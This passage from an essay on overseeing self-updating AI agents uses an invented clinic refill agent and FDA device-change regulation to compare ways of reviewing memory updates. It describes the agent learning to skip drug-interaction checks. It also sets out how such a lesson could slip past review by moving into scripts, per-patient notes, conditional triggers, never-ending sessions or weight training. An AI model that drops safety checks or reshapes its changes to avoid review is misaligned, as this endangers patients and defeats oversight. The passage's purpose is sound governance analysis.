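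A few of the refill agent's memories could work this way, such as a preferred call time chosen from a fixed menu. Adopting the heuristic about skipping interaction checks is more like a pump learning to run without a sensor. A clinic could approve per-patient adaptation in advance and still forbid changes of that kind.

### Drug libraries that hospitals write

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Many hospital pumps contain a drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits. If a nurse enters a dose above a soft limit, the pump warns the nurse, who can override the warning. The pump blocks any dose above a hard limit. The FDA clears the pump and the software that applies the limits, but the hospital's pharmacists write the limits and can revise them without asking the FDA.

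The infusion pump's drug library is probably the best precedent for treating memory as data. A hospital can change what its pumps permit by editing this list of limits, and nobody treats the result as a new pump. But someone qualified chooses each limit and can explain it, whereas the refill agent wrote its own heuristic. The library also restricts what an entry can do, so a bad entry can set the wrong limit but can't turn off limit checking.

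Having the rules in place doesn't guarantee fewer errors. *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps to Improve Medication Safety in Critically Ill Patients* (Rothschild et al., 2005) compared periods when the pumps' warnings were on with periods when they were off. There were 2.41 serious medication errors per 100 patient-days of pump use with the warnings and 2.03 without them, a difference that could have been due to chance. Nurses had bypassed the drug library in about a quarter of infusions. A later library that was harder to bypass might have done better. For the clinic, the lesson is to check whether the agent follows an approved rule, since reviewing the rule's wording won't show that.

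An infusion pump that is switched off or out of wireless range keeps its old drug library until it reconnects, so a hospital may be using two versions on the same day. The same can happen with an agent that loads its memory at the start of a session. If a clinic deletes a bad note at noon, the agent may still follow it in sessions that began that morning.

### Databases with an approved process

A genetic test may find an unusual variant in a patient's DNA without showing whether it causes disease. Experts collect the evidence on each variant in databases, which change as new research appears. The FDA would struggle to review every entry, so under its 2018 guidance it can recognise a database by reviewing how the experts maintain it. The review covers how they weigh evidence, who is qualified to do it, how they handle conflicts of interest, and how they record and revise their conclusions.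 In December 2018 the FDA recognised the expert-reviewed entries of ClinGen, a publicly funded database. Test makers can cite those entries as evidence in their applications.

Entries on genetic variants can stay wrong for a long time. *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (Manrai et al., 2016) examined variants that laboratories had linked to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. Several were harmless and most common among Black Americans, but some patients of African or unspecified ancestry had been told that their variant caused the disease. The original studies had included too few Black people in their comparison groups, and the paper's simulations suggest that including even a small number would probably have prevented the mistake. These misdiagnoses happened before the FDA recognised ClinGen, so they show why the process matters but not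 how well recognition works.

The refill agent's heuristic has a similar flaw. It came only from requests that had passed an interaction check, just as the evidence on the variants came mostly from one part of the population. A good process would include looking for missing cases before turning a pattern into a rule.

A clinic could follow the FDA's example by approving the nightly consolidation process instead of each of its 12 rules. It would review the job's instructions, the evidence required for a rule and the record of where each rule came from. However, trained people carry out the process that the FDA recognised, while a language model may follow the same instructions differently on different nights. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 drew much worse lessons from the same puzzle solutions when it consolidated them one at a time. The clinic would therefore have to keep testing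 the rules after approving the process.

### Assessing companies instead of products

The FDA also tried shifting its focus from products to their makers. Medtech Insight's *AI & Regulation* describes a pilot with nine firms, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and Johnson & Johnson, intended to define good software design so that the FDA could "pre-certify" companies. A company that had shown it developed and monitored software well would face less review of each product.

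The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot ran from 2017 to 2022, when the agency concluded that it would need new legal powers to run such a programme. The FDA never found out whether certified companies would have released safer updates than others, so the pilot is weak evidence for or against certifying companies.

Certifying companies would suit an agent's memory less well than ordinary software, because a certified company writes its own updates, while the developer of the refill agent doesn't write the agent's notes. Certification might still be useful for the parts the developer controls, such as the instructions for what an agent should save.

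### China's distinction between data and algorithms

In 2019, reviewers at China's medical device regulator issued guidance that separates two kinds of update to deep-learning software. In an algorithm-driven update, the company changes the model's design or training method, and generally has to apply for approval. In a data-driven update, the company keeps the design and retrains the model on more data, and needs approval only if tests show a statistically significant difference from the version the regulator last registered.

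New notes seem closer to a data-driven update, while new instructions for the consolidation job seem closer to an algorithm-driven one. This distinction doesn't seem to support exempting memory from review, because under the Chinese rule a company still has to test a data-driven update. Whether the update needs approval depends on the result. The update is also compared with the last registered version, which prevents a company from hiding a large change in many small steps.

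The rule's weakness is that it relies on statistical significance. Suppose an update lowers a device's sensitivity from 90% to 85%, and the company tests each version on 100 sick patients. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 28% of the time, so the difference isn't significant and the update counts as minor. With 1,000 patients for each version, the same difference is clearly significant. A company could therefore avoid filing an application by testing too few cases, unless the regulator requires a large enough test.

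In the FDA's patient monitor example, by contrast, the company has to show that the loss is within a limit, which is harder to do with a small test. The clinic should take the same approach with its agent. Otherwise, a short test of a new rule would nearly always find "no significant change".

### Prompts and retrieval as changes to a device

None of these arrangements was designed for language models. An FDA discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, published on 18 August 2026, is much more relevant to memory. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA notes that such devices can evolve through changes to "models, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails, and other components". The FDA therefore recognizes that a device can change even when its model's weights stay the same.

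That list doesn't settle how the FDA would treat a memory update. A retrieval strategy determines what to show the model, and adding one note to a store doesn't change the strategy. But the note may end up in the model's prompt, where it could have the same effect as a sentence the company wrote there. It would be odd to review the company's sentence but not the note.

According to Innolitics, the FDA also suggests evaluating the "final user-facing device, as configured" for real use, not just the underlying model. This is close to the argument that a clinic approves the agent's model, code and memory together. A developer following this suggestion would have to test the agent with the kind of notes it will have after months of work.

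The paper describes a range of possible reviews. For some changes, a company might only need to document its reasoning within its own quality system, while others might need the FDA's authorisation first. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains how a company could use the original assessment as a baseline. After changing a prompt or the retrieval strategy, the company would rerun the same tests and compare the results. A PCCP might cover some of these changes, but the law firm doubts that companies can describe enough of them in advance.

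The FDA suggests deciding how much evidence a device needs by looking at what the device does and how bad a mistake could be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: giving information, directing an action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting alone. In the FDA's examples, advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on adjusting a long-acting insulin dose carries a lot. Among devices that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

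The refill agent issues renewals on its own, but the possible harm depends on the drug. A mistake with a skin cream is usually much less serious than one with a blood thinner. The clinic could therefore let the agent try a new time-saving heuristic on low-risk renewals and require approval before the agent uses it on any others.

The FDA also raises the possibility that a chatbot could start with general information and become more directive as the conversation continues. Similarly, an agent's memory might lead it, over months, to act where it used to ask, even if no single note appears to give it more freedom. The proposed tests for agents include whether they notice errors in their tools and whether they stop for a person before an irreversible action. A clinic could repeat those two tests regularly, regardless of what the agent had saved.

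None of this is a rule yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it isn't draft or final guidance and doesn't address whether the agency already has the legal power to do what it describes. Covington thinks a formal policy could be months or years away.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The company might repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, or watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, though somebody would have to evaluate those systems too.

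Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That argument applies especially to an agent that starts with an empty memory, because the habits that matter may not exist yet. Innolitics also says the trade would save companies money. It sells services to those companies, so it isn't neutral, but that doesn't weaken its argument about unforeseen failures.

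The main difficulty with monitoring is that it finds a problem only after it has started. Suppose the refill agent issues 100 renewals a day and misses a dangerous interaction in one of every 1,000, or one every ten days. If a clinician reviews a random 5% of renewals, it will take 200 days on average for the sample to include one of these mistakes, and the agent will have made about 20 by then. Running a fixed set of tests every night would find the problem sooner if the set included the interaction that the agent misses. Otherwise, the agent could pass every night while the mistakes continued.

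Random samples can find problems nobody thought to test for, but they find rare ones slowly. A clinic would want to use both methods, and to sample more heavily from high-risk drugs and from renewals where the agent had used a new rule.

It isn't clear that the FDA will agree to the trade. Lenz, an expert on device regulation, notes that the agency has suggested something similar in earlier guidance but, in her firm's experience, "has, in reality, been reluctant" to do it. An April 2026 decision supports her view. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the FDA refused a petition to exempt some radiology software from review before sale, partly because of the limits of monitoring after sale. It added that clearing similar devices in the past didn't remove the need for review.

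Lenz also points out that current quality rules require a company to recheck a device when it changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct design change. One cause is an update to a model that another company owns. Innolitics advises device companies to ask their model supplier for advance notice of updates and the option to stay on a fixed version. The refill agent's clinic would need the same terms, because a new model might respond differently to an old note.

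### What companies and clinicians want

The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS published *GenAI*, a report on the responses. The advice varied widely, and some of the sharpest differences were over who should be responsible for checking a device once it is in use.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. This is reasonable for faults in a model, which a clinic can't inspect, but less convincing for an agent's notes, because the clinic knows its patients and may be the only party allowed to read what the agent has saved about them.

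Business groups worry more about unclear or excessive requirements. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports considering both a device's independence and the consequences of a mistake, but it wants objective criteria, with examples, for classifying devices. It prefers tests of specific tasks to broad judgements of whether a device is "competent". It also opposes treating devices used by patients as riskier by default, since some only provide information for a later doctor's visit.

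The Chamber's most useful point for memory is its warning about abrupt boundaries. If a small difference in how someone describes a device leads to much heavier requirements, companies may design their products around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. A plan for memory could create the same problem. Suppose the refill agent may freely save notes about individual patients, but a person must approve any rule that applies to everyone. The agent could save "skip the interaction check" in 300 patients' files without creating a general rule. Nobody would have to intend this, because the agent might just keep the notes it is allowed to keep. The clinic could count similar notes and review them as one rule once they reach a certain number.

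The argument over responsibility is older than the 2026 paper. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups said manufacturers should do it, and device companies opposed new requirements. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes the industry's view that the existing quality rules are enough. At an FDA advisory committee meeting, a speaker named Dreyer suggested giving some duties to "deployers", the organisations that use a device. Dreyer also recommended monitoring a device's output and separately validating any change in the underlying model.

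If a developer and a clinic each expect the other to check an agent's notes, a heuristic like the one about skipping checks could stay in use for months.

### Where the comparison with devices breaks down

Changes to medical devices are easier to oversee than changes to many AI agents because the devices have a defined purpose. An insulin pump exists to control blood sugar, so its maker and the FDA know which changes matter. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) warns that uncertainty about what a generative AI device can output may make it difficult to confirm the limits of its intended use. The refill agent has a fairly narrow job and could probably keep to a plan. A general assistant that reads email, books travel and writes code has no comparable list of permitted uses, so limiting changes to its intended use would rule out very little.

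Responsibility is also easier to trace for a device than for an agent. One manufacturer applies to the FDA, signs the plan and answers for the updates. An agent may combine one company's model, another's memory system and a third's tools, with notes that come from a clinic's own patients. The FDA observes that companies adapting a general model for a particular purpose usually did not develop it. The agency has suggested a voluntary scheme in which model developers would give it confidential information that device companies could refer to. Device companies would still have to show that their own products were safe. No similar arrangement assigns responsibility for an agent's memory.

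People can also count the emergencies a monitor detects and misses, so the FDA can ask for a minimum sensitivity and check whether a device reaches it. Some of the refill agent's work is equally clear, such as whether it ran the interaction check. Other parts, such as how strongly to word a warning to an anxious patient, have no single right answer. For open-ended output like this, the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a typical clinician. Lenz complains that the paper doesn't help companies decide what a device should be able to do, though any pass mark depends on that. The clinic would face the same problem when choosing the score at which a new rule fails.

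US law requires device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, usually within 30 days of learning about them. Hospitals must also report, but doctors' offices are exempt. The reports are incomplete because someone has to notice the harm and suspect the device, but they still help the FDA connect an injury in one city with similar ones elsewhere. If a refill agent doesn't count as a medical device, its developer has no such duty. A clinic that traced a patient's injury to a bad rule could delete the rule and tell nobody, and other clinics would have no way to learn that their own agents might be saving the same rule.

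## Four rules applied to the same six updates

If no regulator covers the refill agent, the clinic has to decide for itself which updates a person must review. It could adopt one of four rules:

- Rule A: review every change to the code or the weights, and nothing else.
- Rule B: review every update that lasts beyond the current session and can affect something the agent does.
- Rule C: run the agent on a fixed set of test requests after each update, and review the update if the score differs from the baseline's by more than a set margin.
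- Rule D: approve a range of updates and their tests in advance. An update that falls in the range and passes its test takes effect, and a person reviews any other.

Under all four, a review means that a qualified person approves or rejects the update before the agent uses it.

Rules C and D need some details before anyone can apply them. Suppose the clinic has 200 sample refill requests with known correct answers, and sets the margin at 2 percentage points, or four requests. For Rule D, the clinic might write a narrow range that covers contact preferences from a fixed menu, new stock lists from staff, and the merging of duplicate notes. The developer might prefer a wide range that adds any lesson, script or training run meant to speed up refills, with the 200 requests as the test. The table shows whether a person would review each update first:

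| Update | Rule A: code and weights | Rule B: all lasting updates | Rule C: test results | Rule D, narrow range | Rule D, wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Morning calls | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2. New stock list | No | Yes | If enough answers change | No | No |
| 3. Skip the interaction check | No | Yes | Depends on the tests | Yes | Depends on the tests |
| 4. Batch script | Depends on what counts as code | Yes | Only if the tests include a batch | Yes | Only if the tests include a batch |
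| 5. 400 notes into 12 rules | No | Yes | Depends on the tests | Yes | Depends on the tests |
| 6. Overnight training | Yes | Yes | Depends on the tests | Yes | Depends on the tests |

The clinic is invented, and these results follow from the wording of the rules, not from an experiment. A "yes" doesn't mean the reviewer would decide correctly.

### Rule A and the 400 notes

Under Rule A, nobody reviews the readable heuristic about skipping interaction checks, but someone has to review the unreadable result of the overnight training. If the heuristic is among the 400 notes, the agent may have been following it for weeks by the time of that review.

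Keeping transcripts can improve an agent more than training does, which weakens a possible defence of Rule A, that training deserves the attention because it is the more powerful kind of change. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing database queries and organising files. The agent met related tasks one after another and could carry its experience forward by keeping transcripts of past attempts in its context, by training a LoRA add-on, or by doing both. Its average success rate was 28.8% with neither, 37.0% with the best training method, 49.4% with the best way of keeping transcripts, and 51.6% with both. Rule A would have exempted the transcripts, which produced the larger improvement overall, although training did about as well on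 database repairs.

The transcripts also made agents less careful on database repairs. The agents increasingly submitted queries without trying them out first, and they gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Agents trained by reinforcement learning tried out their queries more often, and adding this training to the transcripts gradually restored the habit. Under Rule A, a reviewer would have examined the training that restored the checks here, but not the memory that led agents to skip them. A second training method also made agents try out fewer queries, so training doesn't always help. The parallel with the clinic is loose because these agents kept full transcripts instead of notes and their skipped checks endangered nobody.

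### Is the saved script code?

If "code" means whatever the developer ships with the agent, Rule A exempts the batch script and anything else the agent saves in the memory folder. The FDA defines a device's software by what it does, as "electronic instructions used to control the actions or output" of the device. The script clearly fits that definition, but the sentence about skipping checks arguably does too. If the clinic read the definition that broadly, Rule A would cover nearly as much as Rule B.

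A narrower test is whether a computer can carry out the instructions without the model choosing each step. Once the agent starts the batch script, 60 renewals could go through without the model checking any of them. The heuristic works only if the model reads and follows it. By this test the script is code and the heuristic isn't. This is probably the best reading of Rule A because it covers the update that could do the most harm in the least time. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may replay a skill it learned from one success in a situation the skill no longer fits, and a script would let it do so 60 times in a minute.

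The agent could still save the same procedure as prose ("go through the queue and renew each repeat request") and carry it out step by step. The renewals would take longer but otherwise be the same, and nobody would have reviewed them.

### Morning calls under Rule B

Under Rule B, a person reviews the heuristic, the script, the 12 rules and the training. A person also has to approve the note about morning calls, and until then the agent may keep calling the patient in the evening. The new stock list needs a second person's approval even though staff chose it.

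The condition that an update must be able to affect an action excludes very little. An agent saves notes because it may use them, so the main exceptions are records such as a log it can't read. The clinic could narrow the condition to actions that might harm someone. But then someone would have to judge what each note could lead to before deciding whether it needs review, and that judgment is most of the work of reviewing it.

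### What the test requests contain

Most repeat requests are safe, so an agent that skips the interaction check usually still gives the right answer. The heuristic causes an error only when a repeat request has become dangerous, for instance because another doctor has since prescribed a drug that interacts with the first. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous in this way, a random sample of 200 past requests has only an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of including one. To test for this error reliably, the clinic would have to write such cases deliberately.

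Including them may still not be enough. Suppose the 200 requests include three dangerous repeat requests, and the agent gets all three wrong after saving the heuristic. Its score falls by 1.5 points, which is within the margin, so the heuristic takes effect. The clinic needs a separate limit that allows no new misses on dangerous interactions. It could also record whether the agent ran the check, not only whether the final answer was right. Any repeat request, even a safe one, would then expose the heuristic.

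The FDA advises device companies to take test data from several sites, and generally not from the sites that supplied the training data. A developer could similarly pool dangerous cases from many clinics, since a single clinic may never have seen some of the combinations.

The stock list has the opposite problem, because a harmless update goes to review. If the clinic stops stocking a drug that appears in 12 of the 200 requests, 12 correct answers change, and the agent's score against the old answers falls by 6 points. The batch script changes no answers if the tests present requests one at a time.

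Rule C depends only on how the agent behaves, so it treats updates 5 and 6 alike if they have the same effect on the test requests. If the tests leave out dangerous repeat requests, the habit of skipping checks passes review in either form.

### Who writes the range

With the narrow range, the clinic automatically accepts the morning calls and the stock list and reviews the other four updates. The stock list doesn't cause a false alarm because the plan can set a different test for each kind of update, such as comparing the agent's answers with the new list. With the wide range, the heuristic counts as a lesson that speeds up refills, and whether anyone reviews it depends on the same 200 requests as under Rule C.

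The developer has a reason to prefer the wide range because customers like an agent that learns without interrupting them. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about device companies, which benefit from casting "as wide a net as possible" when they list planned changes. The FDA can refuse a range that is too wide, but nobody outside the clinic would do this for the refill agent, and a clinic behind on its refills might also choose the wide range. The decision should probably be made by someone accountable for a missed drug interaction, such as the lead pharmacist, rather than by whoever is responsible for clearing the queue.

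### The same lesson in another form

The instruction to skip checks could be a note, a line in a script, a remark in a patient's record, one of the 12 rules or a habit in the weights. Changing its form may put it outside the scope of a review rule, even if no one is trying to avoid review.

Rule A is the easiest to avoid because a developer can get many of the effects of training without changing any weights. *Context Training with Active Information Seeking* (2026) describes a method designed to do this. One agent attempts tasks with the help of a text database, and a second agent reads the results and edits the database, much as a training run would adjust the weights. A company subject to Rule A would have good reason to prefer this method, even if it didn't see the choice as evasion.

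Rule B covers such a database, but only if the clinic applies the rule to everything the agent can write and later read. A clinic that reviewed only the memory store would miss a reminder the agent had left in a patient's chart or a calendar entry. Tayebati and colleagues say that their gate does not defend against an agent that makes a behaviour last through another channel. An agent whose session never ended could also avoid Rule B, because none of its changes would outlast the session. The clinic could prevent this by treating any change more than a day old as lasting.

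Under Rule C, a change can escape review if it matters only in conditions that the tests don't reproduce. A note about skipping checks "when more than 50 requests are waiting" would have no effect on tests with an empty queue. Under Rule D, a change can escape review by taking a permitted form, as when the agent saves the same instruction in hundreds of individual patients' files.

Lessons can also move from text into weights. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an agent's stored experience into a LoRA add-on and then takes the original records out of active memory. Before removing the records for a skill, the system tests the model with the add-on but without those records against the original model that still has them, using actions from successful past tasks. It removes the records only if the new version scores at most slightly worse than the original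 and exceeds a fixed minimum.

At the clinic, an add-on that had learned to skip the check could pass this test. If past refills had counted as successes even when the agent skipped the check, the add-on's actions would match the recorded ones. Staff could then no longer find this habit by reading the agent's active memory. Rule A would at least require someone to review the add-on, but the reviewer would need to see the notes that went into it.

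Someone other than the clinic may do the training. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that also turns lessons from users' interactions into weight changes. It needs only records of those interactions, not access to the users' own systems, so a developer with the clinic's records could run it elsewhere. The clinic might not find out unless its contract required notice.

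A rejected lesson can come back as well. If the pharmacist rejects the heuristic on Monday but the clinic keeps the records of approved requests it was learned from, Monday night's consolidation may produce it again. The clinic should keep a list of rejected lessons and compare each new set of rules with it. The overnight training leaves no text to compare, so the clinic would need test requests that show whether each rejected lesson has returned.

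### Records and costs

| Rule | Records the clinic needs | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | Each version of the code and weights, with its test results | The developer, who runs the reviews, and patients harmed by notes that nobody reviewed |
| B | Every update, where it came from, whom it affects and who approved it | Clinic staff, and patients who wait for useful updates |
| C | The test requests, a working copy of the baseline and the result for each request | Whoever writes and runs the tests, and patients whose situations the tests leave out |
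| D | The approved range, the category and test result of each update, and decisions on the rest | The developer and the clinic while they write the plan, then the staff who review exceptions |

Ding and colleagues suggest establishing six things about any stored item: where it came from, which people and tasks it applies to, whether anyone can revise it, what authorizes it to influence an action, whether someone can undo its effects, and how the agent uses it (for example, as evidence, a preference or a skill). These would make a good form for the clinic to fill in. The clinic would need most of the answers for Rules B and D, but could apply Rule A without them.

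### What happens to drift

Rule A does not limit drift through memory. Under Rule B, a person sees every step but may approve each one because it looks reasonable. Tallam calls the result "compositional drift", in which sensible updates add up to behaviour that nobody authorised. A clinic using Rule B would therefore also need to compare the whole agent with the baseline, perhaps every month.

Rules C and D limit drift only on what the tests measure, and the limit depends on which earlier version the clinic uses for comparison. Besides the slow decline described earlier, Feng and colleagues simulated updates that improved steadily at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the diagnostic program's final sensitivity in both simulations:

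| Each update compared with | Updates that slowly get worse (start: 78.8%) | Updates that improve, then fluctuate (start: 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing with the original prevented the slow decline but let the program lose much of what it had gained. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both cases. For the refill agent, that means keeping every approved memory store, not just the latest baseline.

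This protection weakens if the clinic's patients change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual methods for limiting errors over many approvals assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution. If the clinic took on a nursing home, its new patients would take more drugs and have more drug interactions. A test set from the previous year would then be a poor measure of how safe the agent was for them.

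Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. Tallam would set the review interval by the deepest layer that is still changing. For a clinic that trains the weights overnight, that could mean a review every night. Few clinics could manage this, so training once a month and having someone review each run would make more sense.

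### A combined rule

The clinic could also use different rules for different updates:

- A fact about one patient that the agent picks from a fixed menu takes effect immediately.
- Anything that could weaken a safety check or an approval step goes to a person first, whatever its form and whoever wrote it.
- Anything else takes effect if it passes the tests, which allow no new missed interactions. Every three months, someone compares the whole agent with the baseline.

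The note about morning calls would then take effect at once, and the new stock list would only have to pass a test based on its own contents. The pharmacist would review the heuristic, and also the script because it can renew prescriptions without the model checking each one. The clinic could sort the 12 rules one by one. A rule about opening hours would only need to pass the tests, while the pharmacist would review a rule that repeat requests rarely need checking.

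Nobody can sort the overnight training this way, because nobody can tell which lessons the add-on contains. The pharmacist would have to review the whole training run, including the notes that went into it. The clinic can separate the harmless rules from the dangerous ones, but it must accept or reject the add-on as a whole. This is a reason to treat updates 5 and 6 differently, even if the agent behaves identically on Monday after either one.

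The FDA's software guidance supports treating safety checks differently, with an exception the clinic could copy. A company probably doesn't need a new application if it only strengthens or duplicates a safeguard that already works. Similarly, the clinic could let the agent save "check again if the patient mentions a new medicine" once that update had passed the tests. The tests would still be necessary because too many extra checks could delay an urgent prescription.

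The FDA also lets a company release minor changes while a larger one awaits review, if they don't depend on it. The agent could therefore start making morning calls while the heuristic awaits the pharmacist's review. Until that review is finished, the clinic would have to keep the heuristic out of the 400 notes, or the nightly job could put it into use.

The combined rule's main weakness is sorting the updates, because a note like "clinicians prefer short messages" can weaken a safeguard without mentioning one. Code that refuses any renewal without a completed interaction check would limit the damage from sorting mistakes, but it wouldn't restore a warning that the agent left out.

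Three routes are also harder to run than one, and somebody has to settle the borderline cases. If the refill agent saved only five notes a week, the clinic would do better with Rule B, because the pharmacist could read all of them in a few minutes.
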